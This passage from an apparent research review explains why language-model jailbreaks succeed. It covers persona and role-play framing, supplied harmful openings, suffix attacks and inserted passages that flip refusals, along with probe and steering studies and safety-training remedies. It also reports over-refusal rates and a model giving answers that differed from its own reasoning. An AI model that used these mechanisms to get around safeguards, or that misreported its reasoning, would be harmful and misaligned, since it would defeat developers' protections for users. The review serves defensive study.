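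The rewritten requests fit neither possibility. If the model had not registered the harm, its refusal signal should also have been low, but the signal was high and the model still answered. A high reading along the refusal direction therefore does not guarantee a refusal. Chua and colleagues describe successful attacks in general as suppressing refusal before the reply, which does not match their own measurement here. Selection may explain the mismatch, because this kind of attack revises a request until the model answers, and the surviving prompts may be ones on which the signal and the behaviour happen to disagree.

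For persona framing and rewriting, both signals were strong again during the reply. The model seems to represent the harm in what it is writing, but it continues. Chua and colleagues argue that the signals return too late, after the prompt has already determined that the model will answer. They did not test this by moving the signals earlier, but the experiments with supplied openings support it, since adding the harm direction in the second half of a reply had very little effect. They also measured each kind of prompt at the token where its signals peaked, which shows that the signals return at some point but overstates their strength over the whole reply.

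The table covers only one attack method for each kind of jailbreak, so it can't show that all persona jailbreaks behave alike. Chua and colleagues left out suffixes of seemingly meaningless text found by automated search, because *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* had already analysed them. That study found that such suffixes suppress the refusal direction.

The persona result has the best independent support. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four role-play templates on four models and paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. Role-play reduced refusals from between 41.0% and 99.4% to at most 10.4%. They measured how much of the difference between harmful and benign requests survived the role-play with the score

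$$\rho = \frac{\delta\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

Here r is the average difference in activations between harmful and benign requests asked plainly, and δ is the same difference inside the role-play. A score of 1 means δ is as large as r along r's direction, and 0 means δ has no component in that direction.

| Where measured | Score when role-play removed the refusal | Score when the model still refused |
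|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the request | 0.75 to 0.80 | Not compared here |
| Tokens that open the assistant's turn | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

The model still distinguished harmful from benign requests while processing them, but most of that difference had disappeared by the start of the assistant's turn. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back there and, at the best settings, restored refusals in every case, although they chose and tested those settings on the same requests. The start of the assistant's turn therefore affects whether the model refuses, but they do not claim to have found the pathway that carries information there from the request.

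Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split on other jailbreak prompts, where the refusal signal was low overall but the harm signal stayed high for some prompts. A detector built on Qwen2's harm signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Persuasion can evidently prevent a refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful.

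### What a single token can miss

Most of these studies measure the harm signal at one token, usually near the end of the prompt. A low reading there could mean the signal never appeared, or that it was strong at earlier tokens and then faded. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this with probes trained on plain harmful and benign prompts and read at the final token. The table shows how many harmful requests the probes detected in plain prompts and inside jailbreak templates.

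| Model | Plain requests detected | Same requests in jailbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% |

Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens in the missed jailbreaks. In all 279 cases across the three models where the original request could be located in the text, the probe detected harm at the request itself. This is weak evidence that the harm was never hidden, because the probe also gave a high score to at least one token in every benign XSTest prompt.

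A model of how the activations change from token to token did better. It caught 90–95% of the missed jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6–15% of the benign prompts. So the activations for most of the missed jailbreaks still contained information about harm, spread over the user's text. But as with any probe, the language model may not use that information when it replies.

Jailbreak text also often changes how a prompt ends. Chua and colleagues measured the harm score at the last token of the request, so the effect of endings that Chang and colleagues found could partly explain a lower score.

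Wording can have a similar effect. The harm probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* scored harmful prompts in the style of its training data, AdvBench, at 0.97 on average, but unsafe prompts from another collection at only 0.49. Chua and colleagues also took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, so the low harm signal for rewritten requests may show only that they no longer sound like AdvBench. The role-play finding is less open to this problem because Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful and benign requests in matching forms and inside the same template.

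### Do all jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Ball and colleagues found signs that different types of jailbreak work through a similar mechanism. For each type, they calculated the average change it makes to the model's activations, then subtracted this change while the model answered other types of jailbreak. They tested only prompts that had succeeded without the subtraction. Subtracting a jailbreak's change reduced average success rates to between 0% and 14%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left them between 57% and 71%. The effect also carried over between jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues attribute to competing objectives and ones they attribute to mismatched generalisation.

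Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and reached a different conclusion. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can detect more complex patterns. On familiar attack methods, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for random guessing.

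Kirch and colleagues then left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral-8B, which had little safety tuning, did consistently well on unseen attacks. The non-linear probes did not find a universal pattern either, but they were more useful for changing behaviour. Using them to adjust activations in one direction nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, while adjusting in the opposite direction reduced it about as much as further safety training did.

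The two results are compatible if different jailbreaks affect the activations differently but all prevent the same last step towards refusal. Pushing the model back towards refusing could then stop many kinds of jailbreak, while a probe trained on one kind would miss the early signs of another. Transfer also depends on how much a new attack differs from those in the training data. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed and got an AUC of 0.875 on an unseen type of jailbreak template. But all their templates contained the same set of requests, and the AUC fell to 0.725 on a more varied collection.

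Successful jailbreaks therefore probably don't all share a single pattern. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreak inputs resemble safe ones in a small model, but this may be only one of several ways jailbreaks work.

### A change of character

A third possibility is that the jailbreak changes the character the model adopts. Developers train chat models to behave like a helpful and careful assistant. If refusing is part of that role, a model playing a different character might detect the harm but have no tendency to refuse.

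Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for a connection between persona and refusal inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from prompts that told the model to be compliant or the opposite, and added it at layer 20. In Llama, this reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.18, so adding the persona direction did not simply cancel the refusal direction.

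When Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction, refusals depended on the layer.

| Layer where they removed the persona direction | Refusals in Llama |
|---|---|
| No removal | 1.6% |
| 18 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% |
| 22 | 85.9% |
| 24 | 49.8% |

They conclude that persona controls whether a refusal signal leads to a refusal in the late layers. However, the set-up almost guarantees the two most striking results, because removing the direction at layer 20, immediately after adding it, mostly undoes the addition, and removing it at layer 18 comes too early to affect it. The result at layer 22 is better evidence, because removing a random direction there left refusals at 1.6%. By layer 24, some of the effect had apparently spread beyond the original direction.

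The experiment also used no jailbreak prompts. Under persona steering, 56.2% of Llama's replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and only 42.2% counted as real compliance. A direction for being compliant also may not describe a character. It could equally be a direction for following instructions, which would make the result another form of competing objectives.

In one example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a real persona jailbreak moved a Qwen model's activations away from those typical of the default assistant. Ordinary requests for explanations later brought them back. When the researchers kept the activations within the assistant's normal range, the model still took on the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A model can therefore play a character and still refuse, and whether it does may depend on how far the character departs from the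 assistant.

But role-play prompts do more than assign a character. Chowdhury and colleagues divided theirs into a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions, and tested every combination. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. The persona had less room to raise compliance by then, but the scenario and instructions were enough to jailbreak the models in many cases without it.

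*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that suppressing the persona direction and strengthening refusal worked better together than separately in its test of role-play jailbreaks. The attack success rate was 79.5% with the persona direction suppressed, 38.0% with refusal strengthened, and 17.5% with both. The paper suggests that strengthening refusal is not enough because the persona keeps pulling the reply back towards the harmful answer as the model writes. This may not apply to most chat models, which are transformers, because the persona direction opposed refusal only in the tested models that were not transformers.

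### Conflict or missing coverage?

The measurements do not support simply matching blocked refusals with competing objectives and hidden harm with mismatched generalisation.

| Pattern before the reply | Example | As competing objectives | As mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm high, refusal low | Persona framing, role-play | Instructions outweigh the harm | Training never linked harm to refusal in such a context |
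| Harm low, refusal low | Request disguised as code | Explains little | Safety training did not cover this form |
| Harm low, refusal high | Rewritten request | Could explain the answer, but not the low harm signal | Could explain the low harm signal, but not the answer |
| Harm high, request unchanged | Supplied opening | Continuing the text outweighs refusing | Training rarely includes refusals after a harmful opening |

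Ball and colleagues point out that both hypotheses can account for the first row. Aziz and colleagues found that models often registered the harm in requests written in languages with little training text but did not refuse them. Translating a request adds no instruction that competes with refusing, so a high harm signal and a low refusal signal can occur together without any added conflict.

The last row is ambiguous for a similar reason. The base-model experiment suggests that the tendency to continue a text is strong even without safety tuning, as competing objectives would predict. But Qi and colleagues' explanation, that training seldom includes examples of refusing partway through a harmful answer, points to missing coverage. More training on such examples might strengthen refusal enough to outweigh the tendency to continue.

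Low signals in the second row are better evidence of missing coverage but do not prove it. A request may be so well disguised that its harm is hard to detect however much safety data a developer collects. The model's ability to write the harmful answer shows that it interpreted the task correctly, but it may have detected the task's purpose only while writing.

The first row may matter most in practice. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and similar templates produced unsafe replies in 35.7% of cases on average, more than any other category. Encodings and other surface changes to the request did so in 12.0% to 14.9% of cases, although some models may have replied safely only because they could not decode the request. To test whether role-play succeeds through conflict or missing coverage, researchers would have to change the safety data while keeping instruction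 training fixed, then measure whether the harm signal starts to produce refusals on role-play prompts not included in training.

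## Do models that reason first decide any differently?

Most of the models described so far have to start their reply right after the prompt. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, first writes a passage of working, closes it with a special marker, and only then writes the reply. It can open with a neutral word such as "Okay", work out what the request is for, and have all of that working in its input when it reaches the first token of the reply. If x is the prompt and r the reasoning, the chance of a refusal is an average over everything the model might write first:

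$$P(\text{refusal}\mid x) = \sum_r \pi_\theta(r\mid x)\,P(\text{refusal}\mid x, r)$$

Reasoning helps if it makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to refuse benign ones. But the model also writes its reasoning one token at a time, so the tendency to continue whatever has begun may move from the reply to the reasoning.

### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) made the best-known case for having models reason about safety. It attributes jailbreaks and over-refusal partly to models having to respond instantly and partly to their having to infer safety rules from labelled examples. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, puts the relevant safety rules in its prompts, and collects replies whose reasoning refers to them. It then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples,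 so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer benign prompts. Greater caution alone would not explain both improvements. However, o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much the reasoning contributed. OpenAI has since replaced the refusal training it used for o3 with the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe.

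Smaller models that imitate the method are less dependable. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had reasoning models write out reasoning based on safety rules, then trained six chat models on it. They drew eight replies to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single reply had been harmful, more than half of the eight were safe. The harmful replies also had a lower average KL divergence from the model before this training, which suggests that they came from earlier behavior that the training had not replaced. Choosing the reply whose activations least resembled those of the earlier model reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three tests, but lowered performance by about 8% in school mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

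Asking an ordinary chat model to think first has even less effect. When Kim and Kim added a generic instruction to reason step by step, false refusals changed only slightly and in no consistent direction.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on harmful and benign prompts that such models still get wrong. The 2,500 harmful prompts consisted of 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts about risks to national security and public safety. The 2,885 benign prompts came from collections designed to provoke needless refusals. A vote among four classifiers determined whether each final reply counted as a refusal.

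The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token to predict that final outcome. They trained a second probe on the text of the same token.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused | AUC from activations | AUC from the token's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
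| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The AUC (also called AUROC) values are for harmful and benign prompts combined, plus some extra benign prompts. Ri and colleagues emphasise a range of 0.84 to 0.95, apparently for the two kinds taken separately. With a suitable threshold, the probe's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to refusals and answers, was 76% to 88%. The token's text predicted almost nothing, probably because these models open their reasoning similarly whatever the request.

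The activations at that token draw on the whole prompt, so the text of the token alone is a weak control. A classifier trained on the wording of the prompts would have been a stricter control. The prompts also came from several collections, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the benign prompts from one collection but 3.0% of those from another. A probe that only detected which collection a prompt came from would therefore predict some of the refusals.

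A predictable outcome does not mean that the reasoning has no effect on the decision, because a model that worked through every request carefully and always reached the same conclusion would be just as predictable.

### Does the rest of the reasoning change anything?

To test this, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning passages for each prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. They drew eight final replies from each cut-off passage and measured how often those replies disagreed:

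$$\text{Continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\right]$$

Here q is the share of refusals among the eight replies that follow the first B per cent of passage m. The factor of 4 sets the maximum at 1, which occurs when the replies split evenly. If every reply were a coin toss, the expected value would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly. If 95% of replies agreed, the value would be about 0.19.

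All four models scored below 0.2 when given a fifth of a reasoning passage, and lower still when given more. After correcting for the small samples, a score of 0.2 means that two replies to the same fifth of a passage disagree about 11% of the time, so the outcome is usually settled by that point.

But the measure cannot tell what settled it. For a single prompt, the total variation in whether the model refuses splits into two parts:

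$$\bar q\,(1-\bar q) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[q_m(1-q_m)\right] + \text{Var}_m(q_m)$$

The first part is a quarter of the continuation variance, and the second is the variation between reasoning passages. Suppose all eight passages for one prompt always lead to refusals, while for another prompt four always lead to refusals and four always lead to answers. The continuation variance is zero for both prompts, but for the second, the early reasoning determined whether the model refused.

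In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They sampled five reasoning passages per prompt and five replies per passage, then measured how much outcomes varied across passages and within each one. In all four models, outcomes varied substantially less when the passage was fixed, and each model had some prompts on which different passages led to opposite outcomes. So the reasoning affects refusals, at least on those prompts.

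Next they selected prompts of this kind, cut the reasoning after each sentence, and had the model write the rest again. One of the models was a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning it was trained to imitate R1's output. In many cases, whether this model refused or complied was fixed after one sentence, and opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead consistently to different outcomes. The first sentence of reasoning can evidently commit this model to refusing or complying, much as a refusal opening commits an ordinary chat model to refusing.

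In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome settled more gradually. This is the best evidence in these experiments for reasoning that works as intended, but it comes from only 32 prompts, chosen because their outcomes varied. Ri and colleagues also seem to have asked for the reply as soon as they cut the reasoning off. If so, their test would miss any change that the rest of the reasoning might have made to the outcome.

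### Reasoning switched on and off

Ri and colleagues also compared 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to answer both harmful and benign prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. No model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. Counting smaller shifts gave much the same result, with Phi-4-Reasoning a mild exception, and forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little. The comparison should, if anything, favor reasoning, because the models were trained to rely on it, so the lack of a clear benefit is informative.

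Some of the reasoning reads like deliberation. In 15% to 34% of passages, the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer. The researchers drew 100 replies from just before and just after each change, and found that 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters took place when at least 95% of replies already agreed. Of the changes that did have an effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied, so reasoning does occasionally change whether a model refuses.

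GPT-OSS-20B answered the fewest harmful prompts of the four models but also refused the most benign ones, whereas OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both measures. Over-refusal depends heavily on the prompts, though. OpenAI measured it on XSTest, and GPT-OSS-20B refused only 7.9% of benign prompts on that test, compared with 44.9% of the harder benign prompts.

The choice of prompts also affects how well safety methods for reasoning models seem to work. Ri and colleagues tried nine methods on the four models, and none reduced both harmful answers and refusals of benign prompts in any model. One of the methods, *ThinkSafe* (2026), tunes a model on safe reasoning that the model wrote itself. On Qwen3-8B it cut harmful answers from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised refusals of benign prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. In log-odds, refusal rose by 2.7 on harmful prompts and 2.5 on benign ones, so the model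 became more cautious but hardly better at telling the two apart. *ThinkSafe* reports that the average of harmful replies and over-refusals on Qwen3-8B fell from 19.57% to 4.50%, but it too measured over-refusal with XSTest.

*FalseReject* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Training on written reasoning about benign prompts that look toxic made reasoning models much safer, while their results on over-refusal tests stayed nearly perfect. The baseline reasoning models had been trained only on general data and did very poorly on safety, so there was a lot of room for improvement. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead has the model make the safety decision before it reasons, but some over-refusal remains.

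Reasoning should matter most when the harm in a request becomes clear only after the model combines scattered pieces of text, because the model may not have inferred the harm by the first token. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a Qwen 7B model distilled from R1. Both refused every harmful request stated outright but were less reliable when they had to infer the harm. Their over-refusal rates on XSTest were 41.2% and 36.4%, compared with 1.6% before safety tuning.

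### The refusal cliff

Even if the outcome is predictable at the start of the reasoning, the refusal signal in a model that goes on to answer can be strong for part of it, according to *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a linear probe at the last token before the reply, using harmful prompts the model refused and harmless ones it answered, and then applied it at every earlier token.

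In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are fixed and mark the end of the reasoning. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the researchers' safety tests, showed little or no such drop.

The closing tokens are the same every time, so whatever causes the collapse must reach them from earlier text, and attention heads carry that information. Yin and colleagues fed each head's contribution at the cliff to the probe by itself:

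$$s_{i,h} = W^{\top}\Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

W and b are the probe's weights and constant, and Δh is what head h in layer i adds to the activations. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Silencing 3% of heads brought harmful replies below 10% in the poorly aligned models. The researchers warn that silencing heads can damage other abilities, and that models partly compensate for the loss.

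They also used the cliff to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the reasoning from its earlier peak, then kept the 700 examples with the largest drop. Training on this 1.7% of the data reduced harmful replies in two R1-distilled models from 19–38% to 3–6%. Training on the full set reduced them to 1–2.5%.

This shows that a small number of examples can have a large effect, but not that the cliff is the right way to choose them, because the comparison did not include 700 examples chosen at random. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that 1,000 examples from another collection, chosen without reference to any cliff, cut harmful replies in one of the same models from 37.3% to 0.3% but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 25.2%. Yin and colleagues checked general ability after their repair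 but not over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the repair makes models refuse more benign prompts.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Yang and colleagues also studied R1-distilled models, including both of those that Yin and colleagues repaired, but found the collapse at the start of the reasoning rather than the end. While the models processed a harmful prompt, their refusal signals stayed partly in line with those of related chat models. The signals then dropped sharply at the first reasoning token.

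| | Ri and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models showing the effect | Qwen3, Olmo 3, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS | Poorly aligned models, including R1-distilled ones | R1-distilled models |
| What the signal measures | Difference between prompts the model will refuse and prompts it will answer | Resemblance to refused harmful prompts rather than answered harmless ones | Strength along refusal directions from a related chat model |
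| Harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | Plain requests and jailbreaks | Plain requests |
| Finding | Outcome predictable at the first reasoning token | Signal collapses just before the reply | Signal collapses at the first reasoning token |

Ri and colleagues measure whether the outcome is predictable, while Yin and colleagues measure how strong a signal is. Even when a signal stays high throughout the reasoning and then collapses, the collapse can be predictable from the start.

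Another measurement by Ri and colleagues supports this reading. They compared the activations of passages that ended in refusals with those that ended in answers. The two groups were far apart at the first token, much closer together through the middle of the reasoning, and far apart again at the end. A refusal cliff would produce roughly this pattern if the signal were high in both groups during the reasoning and then fell in only one. The same pattern appeared in the R1-distilled Llama model that Yin and colleagues studied.

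The plateau may also reflect harmfulness more than a coming refusal. Yin and colleagues' probe has the same ambiguity as the refusal direction in ordinary chat models, because its two groups of prompts differed in both harmfulness and the model's response. The probe could be detecting a harmful topic during the reasoning and the coming answer only at the closing tokens, much like the split that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. The score would then fall even if the model was never going to refuse.

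*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a similar split in a medical model. Internal signs of safety concern appeared while the model read 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and none of the 20 benign ones. They also appeared for the six harmful requests it answered.

Experiments that change the model's behaviour suggest that both the start and the end of the reasoning affect whether a model refuses. Silencing attention heads at the cliff, at the end of the reasoning, restored refusals. Forcing a single safety-related word at the start also restored them. Yang and colleagues found that this cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in one R1-distilled model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another.

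The findings also partly agree on the effect of reasoning. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made R1-distilled models refuse more often, and three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested answered more harmful prompts when they reasoned. The main open question is whether the cliff is predictable. Researchers could test this by training Ri and colleagues' probe on R1-distilled models, using harmful prompts alone, and checking whether it predicts how far the signal later falls.

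### Closed frontier models

None of these experiments covers the leading closed models. GPT-OSS-20B is the nearest substitute because OpenAI trained it with techniques similar to o3's, but it is far smaller than a frontier model. Ri and colleagues warn against assuming that size alone will fix safety failures. They also point to studies of ordinary reasoning problems, where researchers could often predict the answer from the first tokens' activations on easy questions but much less well on hard ones. Reasoning might likewise make more difference in larger models when requests are borderline, but that is a guess.

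Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, gave harmless replies to 98.45% of violating requests with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking. The margins of error overlap, and the model failed so rarely with standard thinking that longer reasoning could improve little.

During the training of Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, Anthropic saw a number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently despite being unsure, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. Anthropic does not tie these cases to refusals, but they are a reason to doubt that written reasoning fully records how a model reached its reply.

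Outsiders would struggle to repeat the open-model experiments on these systems. Probes require access to the model's activations, and the continuation test requires a way to restart the model from half-finished reasoning. Even refusal counts can mislead, because separate filters intervene, as they did with Fable 5. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all Opus 5 traffic with a probe on the model's activations and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that helps decide whether to block the conversation.

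Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible, but METR used the time to test the model's ability to do AI research. An evaluator with similar access could at least sample many reasoning passages for each borderline request and measure how often they lead to different outcomes.

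## What happens when safety training reaches past the opening?

If safety-tuned models fail because tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, training that changes later tokens should make them fail less often. Qi and colleagues tested this by training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. In a second test, they protected only the first few tokens from change while the model learned a new task.

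### Practice at recovering from a bad start

Ordinary safety data pairs a harmful request x with a refusal r. Qi and colleagues added a harmful answer h to each pair and placed its first k tokens at the start of the reply, as if the model had already written them. The model then had to produce the refusal from that point. They call these "safety recovery examples". The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

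The first term covers only the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful tokens before it. k was 0 in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The second term uses benign prompts x′ with the original model's replies y′, to keep the model's behaviour on ordinary requests unchanged. The weight α was 0.2.

Meta has not published the training pipeline for Llama 2, so Qi and colleagues could not add recovery examples to the original safety tuning. Instead they trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further, using 256 harmful requests.

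| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supplied tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 supplied tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by automated search (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Suffix found by automated search (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings, most harmful reply counted (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, so the training reached deeper. General helpfulness dropped only slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

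Training on more plain refusals would not have produced the same result. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain refusals to the same kind of request, it still gave harmful replies in 75.3% of cases after 25 supplied tokens, compared with 3.8% when it was trained on recovery examples. This supports Qi and colleagues' view that models rarely refuse after a harmful opening because their training data contains few examples of doing so.

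The supplied-token attacks closely resemble the recovery examples, so the training's success against them is the least surprising result. The suffix attacks are a harder test because they change only the prompt. Attackers usually search for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening more likely, which helps them less if the model can still refuse afterward. But nearly a fifth of the suffix attacks still worked, so either the model did not always recover or some suffixes do more than change the opening.

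### The same training on other models

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested recovery examples on five chat models. They used six kinds of jailbreak that change only the prompt, and used phrase matching to count refusals of 50 benign prompts from XSTest.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Benign prompts refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
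| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 28% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 2% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 2% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 6% | 2% |

Three of the models became safer but refused most of the benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. All five still answered more than 95% of ordinary instructions, which may be why the small drop in win rate didn't reveal this problem. Conversation quality scores also fell for four of the five.

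Qwen2.5-14B refused slightly fewer benign prompts after deeper training, so over-refusal is not inevitable. Its improvement was uneven, though, and suffix attacks still succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 46% before. Qi and colleagues chose their settings for Llama-2, so settings better suited to each model might reduce these problems.

### Holding the opening in place

Safety tuning can also come undone when someone trains the model further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, and after only six updates its rate of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. If safety depends mainly on the opening, then protecting those few tokens should prevent most of the damage. To test this, they replaced the usual loss with

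$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning and β_t sets how strongly the loss protects position t. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

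Here ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more probable. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. A token that has become ten times as probable has a weight of about 0.02 at the third position and 0.89 at the tenth. The model can therefore keep learning the body of a new kind of reply while the opening barely changes.

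After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the protected model gave harmful replies in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% for the model trained with the ordinary loss. After fine-tuning on summarisation, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the two models' summarisation scores were similar (50.1 and 51.7).

The protected runs also differed in their learning rate, which Qi and colleagues raised gradually over the first ten updates. They tested this warm-up separately. The table gives the rate of harmful replies after each kind of training.

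| Loss | Harmful answers | Summarisation | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Protected, no warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Protected with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

For summarisation, warm-up alone accounts for nearly all the improvement, so that result is little evidence about whether protecting the opening helps. Qi and colleagues' analysis suggests why a slow start helps. A chat model assigns very high probability to beginning its replies with a stock phrase, while the summarisation examples begin directly with the summary. The first updates are therefore large, and most of the loss of safety happened within the first ten.

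The harmful fine-tuning experiments provide much better evidence, because warm-up alone had no effect in them. The location of the protection also mattered. Weak protection at every position left the rate of harmful replies at 86.2%. Strong protection everywhere cut it to 0.5%, but also reduced accuracy after training on school mathematics to 2.1%, compared with 37.4% when only the opening had strong protection.

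This experiment supports the claim that Llama-2's safety depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply. It does not show that deeper safety would be better, because the method preserves shallow safety. Recovery training, which goes deeper, protected the model less well against harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with the ordinary loss, the recovery-trained model still gave harmful replies in 55.2% of cases.

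### A refusal can change course

Lyu and colleagues argue that extending safety training deeper into a reply is not enough. They let a reply begin as a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, more than 75% of the resulting replies were harmful. Even ten inserted tokens could turn a long refusal into a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues attribute this, too, to autoregressive consistency. As with a supplied opening, an attacker would need control over the reply, so the experiment is more useful for studying the mechanism than for estimating the risk from ordinary users.

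Their remedy is a form of adversarial training, in which the model practises on the cases it currently handles worst. For each harmful request, they create 32 partial replies by inserting a 50-token harmful passage at different points in a refusal. They then choose the partial reply s that maximises

$$\Phi(s) = H(s) - R(s)$$

H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful passage. R is the same average for a short return to refusing, using whichever of four wordings is most likely under the model. Training then minimises the loss on the refusal r from the chosen point s, −ln π(r | s), alongside a loss on benign examples. The chosen point changes as the model improves, so training keeps targeting the position that is currently weakest.

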